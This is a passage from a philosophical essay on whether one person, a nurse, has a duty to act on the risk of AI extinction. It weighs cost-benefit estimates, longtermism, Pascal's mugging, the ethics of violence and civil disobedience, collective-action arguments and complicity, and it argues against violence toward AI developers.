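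Regulators estimate the money value of saving lives from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they value one life at $7 million. That is the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, and at that figure the programme is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount the benefit at 7% a year for ten years, which reduces it to $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

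Spread evenly, the programme would cost the nurse's household of four about $4,850 over the decade and bring it benefits worth about $6,270. She should therefore want the government to pay for it even if she cares about nobody outside her home. Shulman and Thornley likewise say that self-interested Americans have reason to *hope* for such a policy. But if she sent $4,850 to Washington and nobody else did, her family would be no safer.

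The weak point in the calculation is the assumption that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement about a catastrophe that has never happened. Shulman and Thornley call that figure a low bar and think 0.5 is more realistic. If only people now alive are counted, the programme has to cut the risk by at least about 0.08 points to pay for itself. Most of the money would go to pandemics, and at most about $10 billion to AI. On the same assumptions, the AI part would pay for itself if it cut the risk by only 0.002 points, or one in 50,000, so the case for some public spending on AI safety is strong unless the sceptics are almost entirely right.

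### Counting every future generation

Longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future, think these figures leave out nearly everything of value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supposed that Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years. At a century per life, that makes 10 million billion (10¹⁶) future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

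David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, but still rejects the conclusion. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only as much as four centuries of human life, because humanity probably won't last long.

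Suppose people now cut this century's risk, *r*, by a fraction *f*. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of the future after it. Multiplying the two gives *f* × *v*, which doesn't depend on the size of the risk. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is therefore worth a tenth of a century, and removing all of it is worth one century, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

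Later centuries might be better or more populous than ours, so Thorstad also lets their value grow. His results for removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries like the present one, are as follows:

| How the value of a century changes | Risk 20% a century | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stays the same | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows in proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
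| Grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |

Reducing the risk for one century has astronomical value only when the risk is low. People who think humanity is in great danger therefore have less reason to believe it is that valuable, though most of them assume they have more.

They can avoid this result if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century, because of AI and other new technologies, and 0.2% in every century afterwards. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth ten centuries instead of a tenth of one. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis and thinks the evidence for it is poor. Many people who worry about AI hold some version of it, since they expect humanity to be much safer once it has learned to control these systems, but nobody has yet shown that it would be.

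Thorstad (2023) adds in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that Bostrom's tiny reduction isn't tiny. To have a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%, and nobody alive today can keep it that low for ten million centuries.

A reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, objects that we don't know the risk is high and constant, and that this uncertainty favours the longtermists. It compares two economists' views: Nicholas Stern's estimate of 0.1% a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at Stern's rate, and 10,000 at a tenth of it. Someone who finds the two equally credible should expect 5,500 years, which corresponds to a yearly risk of about 0.018%,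 much closer to Ng's figure. The objection is sound, so Thorstad has shown that the importance of the distant future depends on guesses about centuries nobody can observe, but not that the distant future is unimportant.

The nurse doesn't need to settle this. Häggström thinks longtermism has a lot of merit but has come to see it as an "impractical detour", because AI might kill people who are alive now. Shulman and Thornley give another reason to leave longtermism out of public policy. A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss might cut Social Security and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and voters would throw it out.

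### Tiny chances of enormous harm

The size of the stakes might supply the argument's missing premise. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, and the nurse's letter has one chance in a trillion of saving them, then writing it saves 10,000 lives on average. On this reasoning, she would have to write the letter even if it had almost no chance of working.

Bostrom set out the problem with this reasoning in a short dialogue called "Pascal's Mugging" (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* quotes Bostrom's figures, in which Pascal thinks there is one chance in ten quadrillion that the mugger can do it and values the money at one happy day. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. On average, Pascal would receive 100 happy days in exchange for one. He can find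 no flaw in the mathematics, so he gives up his wallet.

In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger relies on research instead of magic. He shows Pascal research on how long the Earth will stay habitable and gets him to agree that about ten quadrillion people could live in the future. If giving up the wallet had even one chance in a quadrillion of preventing extinction, it would save about ten lives on average. Anyone could make the same demand for a cause by citing a large enough number of lives at stake.

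Most readers conclude that Pascal should keep his money, but Hayden Wilkinson argues in "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022) that this is harder to defend than it looks. Suppose you could save 1,000 people for certain, or have a 99% chance of saving 10,000. The second option seems better, and so does giving up a hundredth of your remaining chance to save ten times as many people again. After 1,375 such steps, your chance is below one in a million, and if each step was an improvement, the last gamble is better than the certain rescue. To reject that conclusion, you must either say that at some step the slight loss of chance outweighs saving ten times as many people, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

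Wilkinson also argued that people who refuse such gambles may have to let their choices depend on irrelevant facts, such as how well people lived in a distant ancient civilisation. His arguments show that ignoring small chances creates problems, but not that any particular small chance is real. By the 1,375th step, the number of people saved is also far larger than the universe could hold.

One reply is to ignore chances that are small enough, which Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have each defended. But it is hard to know where to draw the line, since a factory owner could split one serious risk into a thousand parts and ignore each of them. Another reply is that the bigger the mugger's promise, the less we should believe it, so the probability may fall faster than the reward grows. A third is that a different stranger might reward Pascal just as lavishly for keeping his wallet, and the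 two possibilities cancel out unless Pascal has evidence favouring one of them.

These replies work well against a man promising magic, but by most experts' estimates, AI doesn't present society with that kind of case. Shulman and Thornley's programme would have at least one chance in a thousand of preventing a catastrophe within a decade. Their comparison with traffic implies that an American's chance of dying in a car accident over the same period is also about one in a thousand, and people don't treat crash barriers as a case of Pascal's mugging. But if Jerry Kaplan was right, in his conversation with Mounk, to consider extinction by AI about as likely as an alien landing, society would be in Pascal's position too.

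The nurse's own chance of changing the outcome is tiny, whatever the experts say. But EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* argues that working on such risks is no more a case of Pascal's mugging than voting is.

The reply is only partly right, because past elections give us some idea of how often one vote matters, and there is no such record for letters about AI. Still, the comparison shows that her chance is small because millions of people share the work, whereas the mugger's is small because his story is nearly incredible. If every voter ignored chances below one in a million, hardly anyone would vote for president, and the electorate would give up a decision it certainly controls.

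She still shouldn't rest a duty on the multiplication alone, because nobody can tell whether her letter's chance is one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion, and the smaller chance would reduce the 10,000 lives to ten. The letter might also do harm, for example by supporting a bad law. It makes more sense for her to treat writing it as ordinary politics, where people judge a small contribution partly by what it adds to everyone else's.

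### Whether the stakes could justify violence

Critics can object that the argument from scale justifies too much. If a risk to eight billion lives can oblige someone to give up an evening, it might also seem to permit her to break the law or hurt someone.

The worry already has a real example. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home early on 10 April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Within 48 hours police also arrested two people,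 reportedly unconnected to him, for shooting at the house, then released them while the investigation continued.

PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in AI safety also quickly condemned it, though many social media users cheered. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words.

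Transformer suggests that an attacker might see himself as choosing the lesser evil, like someone who diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of many. But most people believe there are things we may not do to a person even to save others. For example, a nurse may not kill a healthy visitor so that surgeons can give his organs to five dying patients. The same constraint rules out attacks on developers' homes and families, whether or not the attacks would work.

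Some philosophers think that such constraints give way when enough lives are at stake, and an AI catastrophe could kill eight billion people. Even on their view, an attacker would need to know far more than he does to justify violence. In the trolley case, we know that the people on the track will die, that pulling the lever will save them and that nothing else will. An attacker would know none of this about AI. Experts disagree about whether the catastrophe is coming, rival companies would carry on without one executive, and voters, courts and legislatures can still act. The passengers of Flight 93 are not a precedent either, because they used force against men who were attacking them at that moment, when nobody else could help.

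People who consider violence also have particular reason to distrust their own judgement. Shulman and Thornley point out that, among companies racing to build AI, the ones that most underestimate the danger are the most likely to deploy it. Similarly, if thousands of people privately ask whether the danger justifies violence, the few who say yes will tend to be those who most overestimate the danger or the good an attack would do.

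Violence would probably also make a catastrophe harder to prevent. It gives companies a reason to become more secretive, and it lets opponents of regulation treat peaceful campaigners as accomplices. Approval online doesn't make up for this, because campaigners need the support of legislators and cautious voters. But the likely backlash shouldn't be the only objection to violence, because then violence would be acceptable whenever someone could avoid the backlash.

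The case for writing a letter still holds under these limits, since a letter violates nobody's rights. But the limits do mean that the stakes alone never settle what a person should do. Someone who agrees that she may not burn down a house, even with eight billion lives at stake, can't then claim that the number alone proves a duty.

### Nonviolent civil disobedience

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. Sitting down in the entrance of an AI company and waiting for the police would be an example. The March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office that Transformer describes, with at most a couple of hundred people holding signs, was an ordinary demonstration, which needs no special justification in a democracy.

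A protester who sits in a doorway is trying to persuade other people, while an arsonist tries to make the decision for them. The protester acts openly and accepts arrest, so she bears most of the consequences herself. Because experts are so divided about the risks of AI, it also matters a great deal that if she turns out to be wrong, she will have delayed some office workers for a morning and killed no one.

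Civil disobedience still needs a justification, because it imposes on other people and breaks rules that everyone else has to follow. Rawls thought it was normally justified only against serious and clear injustice, such as denying a minority the vote, and only after ordinary appeals had failed. Exposing everyone to a risk of death from AI without democratic consent looks like a serious injustice if Häggström is right about the size of the risk, but it is hardly a clear one while informed people disagree about that. Other philosophers set less demanding conditions. Candice Delmas argued in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that people sometimes have a duty to resist injustice, even by breaking the law.

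The nurse is far from having such a duty. She hasn't yet tried the ordinary appeals, and an arrest could put her nursing licence at risk, and with it the income of her household of four. She might well be justified in joining a peaceful sit-in if her letters went unanswered, but a colleague who kept to writing letters would have done nothing wrong.

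## Whether one person's effort makes a difference

Whether the nurse posts her letters or throws them away, AI companies will almost certainly build the same systems on the same dates. The no-difference argument treats this as an excuse for doing nothing:

1. A person has a duty to act for the sake of an outcome only if her act would change that outcome for the better.
2. The future of AI will be the same whether or not the nurse writes.
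3. So she has no duty to write for the sake of that future.

Gunnemyr (2021) calls this kind of reasoning the inefficacy argument in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*. Even if the argument succeeds, she might have another reason to write, such as a promise to a friend. Someone who rejects the conclusion can deny the first premise by showing that people sometimes have to join in even when their own part changes nothing, or the second by showing that her letter has at least a small chance of mattering.

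### The Sunday drive

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) gave the best-known version of the argument in *It's Not My Fault*. He went through the moral principles that might require individuals to cut their greenhouse gas emissions and concluded that none of them does. His example is a man who drives a fuel-hungry SUV on a Sunday just for fun.

*It's Not My Fault* accepts that governments must deal with climate change and that the United States has a special obligation to do so. It also accepts that staying at home would be morally better than going for the drive, and that people who regularly waste fuel should perhaps feel ashamed. Sinnott-Armstrong even thinks individuals have a duty to get their governments to act. He denies only that the driver violates a moral obligation by going out. He would rather someone enjoyed a Sunday drive while campaigning to make such drives illegal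 than stayed at home and thought that was enough.

His main reason is that the drive harms nobody. The climate will change even if the man stays at home, and it wouldn't change if he were the only person driving. Sinnott-Armstrong compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is already in flood.

Sinnott-Armstrong admits that an act can sometimes do harm even if the harm would have happened without it. Suppose that three people are enough to push a car off a cliff with someone inside, and five are already pushing. A sixth person who joins in harms the passenger. Sinnott-Armstrong says this is because the sixth person acts unusually and intends the harm, while pleasure drives are common and the driver intends no harm. But the fact that everyone else does the same is a poor defence. Skjerve and Lavik (2019), in *Don't Join the Joyride*, point out that people could have used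 it to support slavery in the American South.

Sinnott-Armstrong also denies that an individual inherits the duties of a group. The government ought to repair an unsafe bridge, but if it doesn't, a passer-by has no duty to rebuild the bridge, or even to fill one crack, although the bridge would be safe if everyone filled one. The passer-by does have a duty to press the government to repair it.

The nurse can't cite Sinnott-Armstrong as an excuse for not writing to Congress, because that is just the sort of thing he thinks people must do. Yet his reason for excusing the driver seems to excuse her too, since one letter is about as unlikely to produce a law as one drive is to produce a storm. He could answer that political action can achieve more, because a single law binds millions of drivers. But that answer relies on a small chance of a large effect, which the drive may have too.

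### Parfit's mistakes

Derek Parfit had argued against this kind of reasoning two decades earlier. "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), lists errors people make about what one person contributes to a large group.

Dividing credit equally among everyone who helps can make one person's contribution look too valuable. In Parfit's example, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. Four are on their way. You could join them as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If the five of you divided the credit equally, your share would be 20 miners, which sounds better than saving ten people. But only the ten people need your help, because the other four will save the miners anyway. Parfit concluded that you should compare what happens if you act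 with what happens if you don't.

Dividing the credit can also make a contribution look smaller than it is. If only four people can reach the platform and you are one of them, your equal share is 25 lives. Even if you could save 50 people somewhere else, you should still go to the platform, because all hundred miners will die if you don't.

Another mistake is to look only at the effects of single acts. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither changed the outcome, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

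He later took this back in a rough draft called *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), where he wrote that the mistake had been his own and that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. His original claim is still attractive, but anyone who relies on it now has to defend it without his support. The claim may not be needed in the shooting case, because each killer could have expected that the other might miss.

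A third mistake is to ignore tiny chances. If 100 nuclear reactors each had 1,000 components, and each component had a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day and causing a disaster, we should expect a disaster about every ten days. Parfit thought we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when it could affect a huge number of people or when people will take it a huge number of times.

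The other two mistakes are to ignore effects because they are very small or because nobody can notice them. In Parfit's example, a thousand wounded men lie in the desert, and a thousand other people each have a pint of water. If one person pours her pint into a water cart shared among the men, each man gets an extra thousandth of a pint, which he probably couldn't detect. If unnoticeable benefits counted for nothing, nobody would have a reason to pour, and the men would go thirsty. Parfit added that someone who knows the cart is already full has no reason to pour in more, because her pint would only overflow. The nurse can hardly claim that campaigning for safer AI already has all the help it can use.

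### The chance of tipping the balance

Shelly Kagan developed the point about small chances into a general answer to the no-difference argument. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) describes a butcher who buys chickens in crates of 25. He doesn't notice individual sales, but he orders another crate each time he sells about 25. Kagan assumes that factory farming makes a chicken suffer more than a customer enjoys eating it.

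| Chickens sold today | Crates reordered | Crates if one customer had stayed away | Extra chickens due to her purchase |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 66 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 67 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 75 | 3 | 2 | 25 |

On most days, the customer makes no difference. But if she has no idea how many other people will buy chickens, she has a 1 in 25 chance of belonging to a group of buyers whose size is a multiple of 25. The *expected effect* of her purchase is the size of the possible effect multiplied by its probability, or 25 × 1/25, which is one chicken. This is the same as if the butcher rang the farm after every sale. The size of the crate doesn't matter, since with a crate of 1,000 she would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing farmers to raise 1,000 more chickens. Kagan concludes that she shouldn't buy the chicken unless she has unusual information, such as a reliable report that exactly 66 other people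 will buy one today.

If letters worked like chicken purchases, the nurse could use the same calculation. Suppose a senator changes one vote on AI for every 1,000 letters she receives. The nurse's letter would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing a vote, so its expected effect would be a thousandth of the effect of 1,000 letters.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that this calculation usually fails because people tend to know something about where the tipping points are. He imagines a man called Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000 to customers, and sells the rest to a neighbour, who burns them. If he ever sold more than 18,000 to customers, he would print 25,000 the next month. But one more customer has far less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing those 5,000 extra shirts to be printed, because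 sales never come near 18,000. Her expected effect is practically zero, although the average effect of all Richard's customers is not.

The unsold shirts act as a buffer, and Budolfson finds similar buffers in real supply chains. Supermarkets and wholesalers sell out-of-date meat for dog food. Many American ranchers raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, so a one-cent change in the price of beef hardly affects the size of their herds. If there is some slack at every stage, one shopper's decision probably won't affect the farm.

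Budolfson has a good objection to Kagan's formula but may exaggerate how long buffers last. A shop that throws away 30 chickens a week is losing money and will eventually order fewer, and a rival who prints only as many shirts as he can sell might put Richard out of business. Politicians face much less of this pressure. A senator with a safe seat can ignore thousands of letters throughout her career and lose nothing. So the objection is probably stronger against the nurse's letters than against giving up chicken.

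His reasoning is also encouraging, because if most contributions can't affect the outcome, those made near a tipping point matter much more than the average. A letter about a bill two votes short in committee is a better use of the nurse's evening than one about a bill nobody expects to pass.

### Harms without a threshold

Kagan's argument depends on a tipping point, but some cases don't seem to have one. He adapts an example from Parfit in which a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine. Each switch increases the current too slightly for the victim to feel the change, but with all of them on, the victim is in agony. Nobody who flips a switch seems to make his pain worse.

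Kagan replies that such a case is impossible. Suppose we ask the victim at every setting whether he is in pain. With no switches on, he says no. If each setting felt exactly like the one before, he would give the same answer every time, and he would still say no with all thousand switches on. But by then he says yes, so at least one switch must change how he feels, even if only enough to make him complain eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. Anyone who flips a switch therefore risks flipping that one.

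In "Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm" (2011), Julia Nefsky objected that his argument assumes a sharp boundary where there may not be one. A man who loses his hair ends up bald, but no single hair makes the difference. Pain might be vague in the same way. The victim's answer has to change at some switch, but it might be the 412th today and the 430th tomorrow, with no difference in how much he suffers. If so, there may be no decisive switch, and so nobody who could be blamed for the risk of flipping it.

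Some outcomes the nurse might contribute to are vague like this. No particular letter makes Congress start taking AI seriously, just as losing no particular hair makes a man bald. Laws are different, because they pass or fail on a definite number of votes.

Nefsky's own solution, in "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference" (2017), was to reject the assumption that an act is pointless unless it makes a difference. She argued that an act can help to bring about a result even if the result doesn't depend on it. The act helps if, at the time, the result might still fail to happen partly because too few people do this kind of thing. Each person who pours a pint into the water cart is therefore helping until the cart is full, because until then the wounded men might go thirsty if too few people pour.

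By this test, the nurse can help. Congress might fail to pass a good AI law partly because too few voters asked for one, and as long as that is possible, her letter isn't superfluous. Someone could object that "helping" means nothing if the outcome is the same either way. Nefsky's account does explain why it would be a mistake to tell everyone at the water cart to go home. But it doesn't settle how strong the nurse's reason to help is, or whether she should help with AI or malaria, since she could help with either. To compare causes, she still has to estimate how much good each would do.

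### Is the outcome already settled?

Skjerve and Lavik think philosophers mistakenly lump together three types of case. In a *drop-in-the-ocean* case, each act has a tiny but real effect, and the effects add up. In an *overkill* case, the outcome will happen whatever a person does. In an *emergence* case, no single act does any good or harm, but many acts together do.

Skjerve and Lavik think that drop-in-the-ocean cases clearly create duties. It would be wrong to pinch a stranger's finger for no reason, even if it hurt only for a second, though a small harm can be acceptable when it brings a large enough benefit. Overkill cases are harder. In one example, a passenger on a plane has a violent reaction to nuts, and the man in the next row goes on eating his peanuts because the damage is already done. Most people would think badly of him, but Skjerve and Lavik leave open whether he has violated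 a duty.

People who say "they'll build it whatever we do" are treating AI as an overkill case, which requires more knowledge than anyone has. Skjerve and Lavik similarly argue that nobody can be sure the climate has passed the point of no return, or that voters in rich countries won't change their minds after some disaster. Anthropic's decision to delay a training run also shows that the schedule for AI development is not completely fixed.

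A letter about an AI bill is closer to an emergence case with a threshold. Skjerve and Lavik compare such cases to vaccination against measles. If nearly every child in a town is vaccinated, one family's refusal harms nobody, but if enough families refuse, the disease will reach people who can't be vaccinated. One child is very unlikely to make the difference, but the parents don't know whether the outcome is already settled. A conversation is more like a drop in the ocean. If the nurse explains the evidence to a colleague in the break room, one more person understands it, whether or not Congress acts.

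*It's Not My Fault* gives an example on the other side, in which everyone in an airport is talking loudly and some people miss their flights because they can't hear the announcements. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks a traveller does nothing wrong by talking as loudly as the rest, because the harm will happen anyway. Skjerve and Lavik agree that the traveller does nothing wrong, but they think this is because so little is at stake and nobody has asked for quiet. If an electric cart had hit several people and the paramedics couldn't hear each other over the noise, a traveller could hardly defend himself by saying that everyone else was shouting too. AI resembles this second case at least in how much may be at stake.

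### The chance that one vote decides an election

One person's chance of making a difference is easiest to estimate for voting, because people have counted votes for a long time. Parfit used an estimate that a voter in a large, closely fought state has about one chance in 100 million of deciding a presidential election. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin made a more careful estimate in "What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?" (2012). They used polls from a week before the 2008 election to estimate how likely each state was to decide the Electoral College and, if it did, how likely its vote was to be tied. The average voter's chance of deciding the election was about 1 in 60 million. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, it was about 1 in 10 million.

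Suppose the better candidate would make each of 330 million Americans $100 better off, on average. The total gain is $33 billion, and a 1 in 60 million chance of producing it is worth $550, which justifies an hour in a queue. But the nurse's own household would gain only $400, and the same chance of $400 is worth less than a thousandth of a cent. Voting makes sense here only if she counts the benefits to other people.

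Her actual chance is probably much worse than the average, because she lives in Ohio, which Donald Trump won by 11 points in 2024. Some calculations also give a chance so small that voting looks absurd even for an altruist. If an election for governor has six million voters, and each independently has a 51% chance of voting for the favourite, the probability of a tie starts with more than 500 zeros after the decimal point.

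Zach Barnett explained the flaw in this method in "Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome" (2020). The coin model assumes that we know the weight of the coins exactly, but polls are often wrong by several points. Barnett started instead with the underdog's chance of winning, say 10%. With six million voters, the underdog could win by about three million different margins, from a few votes to all of them. Narrow upsets are more likely than huge ones, so a near tie must be at least as likely as the average upset. Its chance is therefore at least 10% divided by three million, or 1 in 30 million.

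If the better governor is worth $100 to each of 12 million residents, a vote is worth at least $40 to the state. The nurse values an hour at about $33, so an hour spent voting is worthwhile for her, though not by much. Barnett concluded that it is often rational to vote to change the outcome. His argument works only when the underdog has a real chance. In a race that everyone knows is hopeless, the voter is in the same position as Richard's customer.

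### The expected-lives calculation

The nurse can try a similar calculation for AI, but she has to make up the numbers. Suppose one million people each spend three hours a week for a year pressing for safer AI, and together they cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each person cuts the risk by one in 100 million. Since extinction would kill eight billion people, that works out to 80 lives saved per person. More pessimistically, suppose ten million people do the same work and cut the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

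The table values a life at $10 million, somewhat above the lowest figure that American transport regulators use.

| Invented inputs | One million people cut the risk by 1 point | Ten million people cut the risk by 0.01 points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average share of the reduction | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 billion |
| Expected lives saved per person | 80 | 0.08 |
| Value to the nurse's household of four | 40 cents | 0.04 cents |
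| Value to everyone | $800 million | $800,000 |

If three hours of her time are worth $100, giving three hours a week for a year costs her $5,200. Someone who cares only about her own household would stay at home in both cases, since she would be paying $5,200 for an expected benefit of at most 40 cents. Someone who counts everyone's life equally would take part in both. The two agree about the risk, how much one person can do and what a life is worth, but they differ over whether to multiply the same small chance by the four lives in the household or by eight billion. For the work to be worth her time, the person who cares only about her household would need about one chance in 7,700 of preventing the catastrophe, while the person who counts everyone equally would need only one in 15 trillion.

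Most people are somewhere in between. Suppose the nurse cares about a stranger one ten-thousandth as much as she does about a member of her household. The work is then worth about $80,000 to her in the first case and about $80 in the second, so she should do it only in the first. For someone who cares a little about strangers, whether the work is worth doing depends on the invented inputs.

The calculation also assumes that the nurse would achieve as much as the average campaigner, which is the same mistake as the one about the miners. An average share is the total achievement divided by the number of people, but her decision should depend on her marginal effect, which is what she would add to everyone else's work.

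One person's effect can differ greatly from the average. Early campaigners might write the model bills and find the sympathetic senators, leaving less for later ones to do. If the first 100,000 of a million people achieved nine-tenths of the reduction, they would save 720 lives each and the other 900,000 would save about nine each, though the average would still be 80.

Thresholds can make the gap even wider. Suppose the whole reduction depends on one law, which will pass if enough people campaign for it. The nurse knows only that the number of campaigners will be within 500,000 of the number required, above or below, and that every result in that range is equally likely. She would then have one chance in a million of deciding whether the law passes. Success would save 80 million lives on average, so her expected effect would again be 80 lives. But if she had good evidence that the campaign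 would fall 400,000 people short, her effect this year would be close to zero. She would then need some other reason to take part, such as making next year's campaign larger.

### How AI differs from emissions

Cullity (2019), in *Climate harms*, estimates the harm that one person's emissions do as an average share of the total harm. He projects that the world's emissions during his lifetime will cause 540 million deaths and 585 billion cases of serious harm over the next thousand years. Someone in a high-emitting country produces about one two-billionth of those emissions, so their expected harm is about a quarter of a death and 290 cases of serious harm. Cullity admits that much in the calculation is open to question, but thinks the result is more likely too low than too high.

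Averaging is reasonable here because a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in Ohio is as likely to cause harm as a tonne emitted anywhere else. Efforts to influence AI are not interchangeable, because a few companies and governments make the decisions. The chief scientist of an AI company can do far more than a nurse. Suppose that 1,000 insiders account for half of the one-point reduction, and 999,000 members of the public for the other half. Each insider would save 40,000 lives on average, and each member of the public about 40. A letter from the nurse also has to get through her senator's office, a committee, both houses of Congress and a company's lawyers, and each stage may have a buffer.

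On the other hand, change can happen quickly because so few people make the decisions. A handful of executives could postpone a training run in an afternoon, whereas billions of people would have to change their habits to stop the climate from warming. If public pressure does reach those executives, it could have an unusually large effect.

Nobody knows how much pressure that would take. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming follows from a given quantity of emissions, but there is no similar estimate of how letters affect AI laws. Some field experiments have tested whether messages from constituents change how legislators vote, but the nurse can't learn from them how close a particular AI bill is to passing. This uncertainty helps her a little, because Budolfson's objection is strongest when people know that the tipping point is far away.

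Efforts to influence AI can also backfire. If public anger made the most careful company slow down while a reckless one carried on, the letters might have increased the danger. Cullity considers a similar possibility for emissions, that weather is so chaotic that one person's driving sometimes causes a storm and sometimes prevents one. But climate records show that more carbon means more dangerous weather overall, so a driver can still tell that the expected effect of his emissions is bad. The nurse has no comparable record showing that more letters mean safer AI.

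Suppose her campaign would save 80 lives for each person who takes part if it is right, and lose 80 if it is mistaken. If she is 55% confident that it is right, her expected effect is 44 lives saved minus 36 lost, or a net eight saved. At 50% confidence it is zero, however many people AI might kill, and at 45% she would do better to stay at home. So the time she spends finding out which actions are useful could matter more than any letter she writes afterwards.

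## Duties that do not depend on making a difference

If the nurse's letters, votes and conversations will have no effect on AI, anyone who thinks she still owes something has to reject the first premise of the no-difference argument, that a person has a duty to act for the sake of an outcome only if her act would improve it. Several philosophers have argued against this premise, mostly in discussing war, sweatshops or climate change. Some base the duty on what a person takes part in, others on what she could do together with other people, and others on her character.

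### Taking part in a wrong

In February 1945 Allied aircraft firebombed Dresden. According to Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, 8,000 crewmen in 1,000 planes probably killed 35,000 civilians in one night without bringing victory closer. The historian Andrew Knapp puts the death toll at 25,000. Either way, just as many people would have died if 999 planes had flown, so each crewman could truthfully say that he made no difference.

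In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz holds every participant in the raid accountable anyway. Under his "Complicity Principle", which Pauer-Studer quotes in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, a person is accountable for what others do when she intentionally participates in the wrong they do or the harm they cause. She is also accountable for what she and the others do together, "independently of the actual difference" she makes.

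On this view, the person's intention to do her part in something the group does is what matters. In Kutz's example, one friend buys wine and another buys cheese for a picnic. Neither purchase is a picnic, but explaining either one requires mentioning the picnic. Similarly, a crewman who meant to play his part in the raid can say "we destroyed Dresden", though not "I destroyed Dresden". Levine doesn't think anyone should accuse the crewman of homicide, but he does think the crewman owes regret and self-scrutiny that someone at home in Iowa doesn't. He thinks a crewman who shrugged off the raid because he hadn't affected the number of dead would be morally defective.

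The nurse is like the person in Iowa. She doesn't build AI systems or intend that anyone should. Using a chatbot at work doesn't make her a partner in its maker's plans, just as riding a bus doesn't make her a partner in the bus company's. Even drivers and other polluters fall outside the ordinary form of the principle. In a later chapter, *Problematic Accountability*, Kutz accepts that they are not intentional participants in a collective act of pollution, so he has to look for another basis for holding them accountable.

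An employee of an AI company is in a different position. Kutz describes an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Even if he dislikes the mines, he is complicit because he keeps working with the company. Kutz also describes Miriam, who has pacifist leanings and works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. An engineer who trains AI models makes the same excuse if she says that she only improves the code.

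Pauer-Studer agrees that the excuse is bad but thinks Kutz gives the wrong reason. Kutz relies on the claim that Miriam couldn't sustain her story psychologically, but some people deceive themselves well enough to do so. Pauer-Studer asks instead whether the employee's description of her job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the organisation that created it. This test seems fairer to people who join an AI company to make its systems safer. Their description of their job is coherent if the company lets their findings change what it builds, but not if it ignores them.

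A more serious objection is that Dresden may not show what Kutz thinks it does. *Complicity and causality* (Gardner, 2007) argues that nobody can participate in another person's wrong without contributing causally to it. The crewmen did contribute, since a bomb can kill a man who would have died a minute later from the next one. If Gardner is right, the crewmen caused harm that would have happened anyway, and intention alone isn't enough for complicity. The nurse has neither the intention nor any obvious causal role, so she isn't complicit on either view.

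The principle also applies only if the group does something wrong. If Häggström is right that AI companies wrong people by exposing them to danger without their consent, an employee may already be complicit, even if no catastrophe happens. If the danger is as small as Kaplan thinks, the companies may be doing nothing wrong, in which case she is not complicit.

### Belonging to an unjust system

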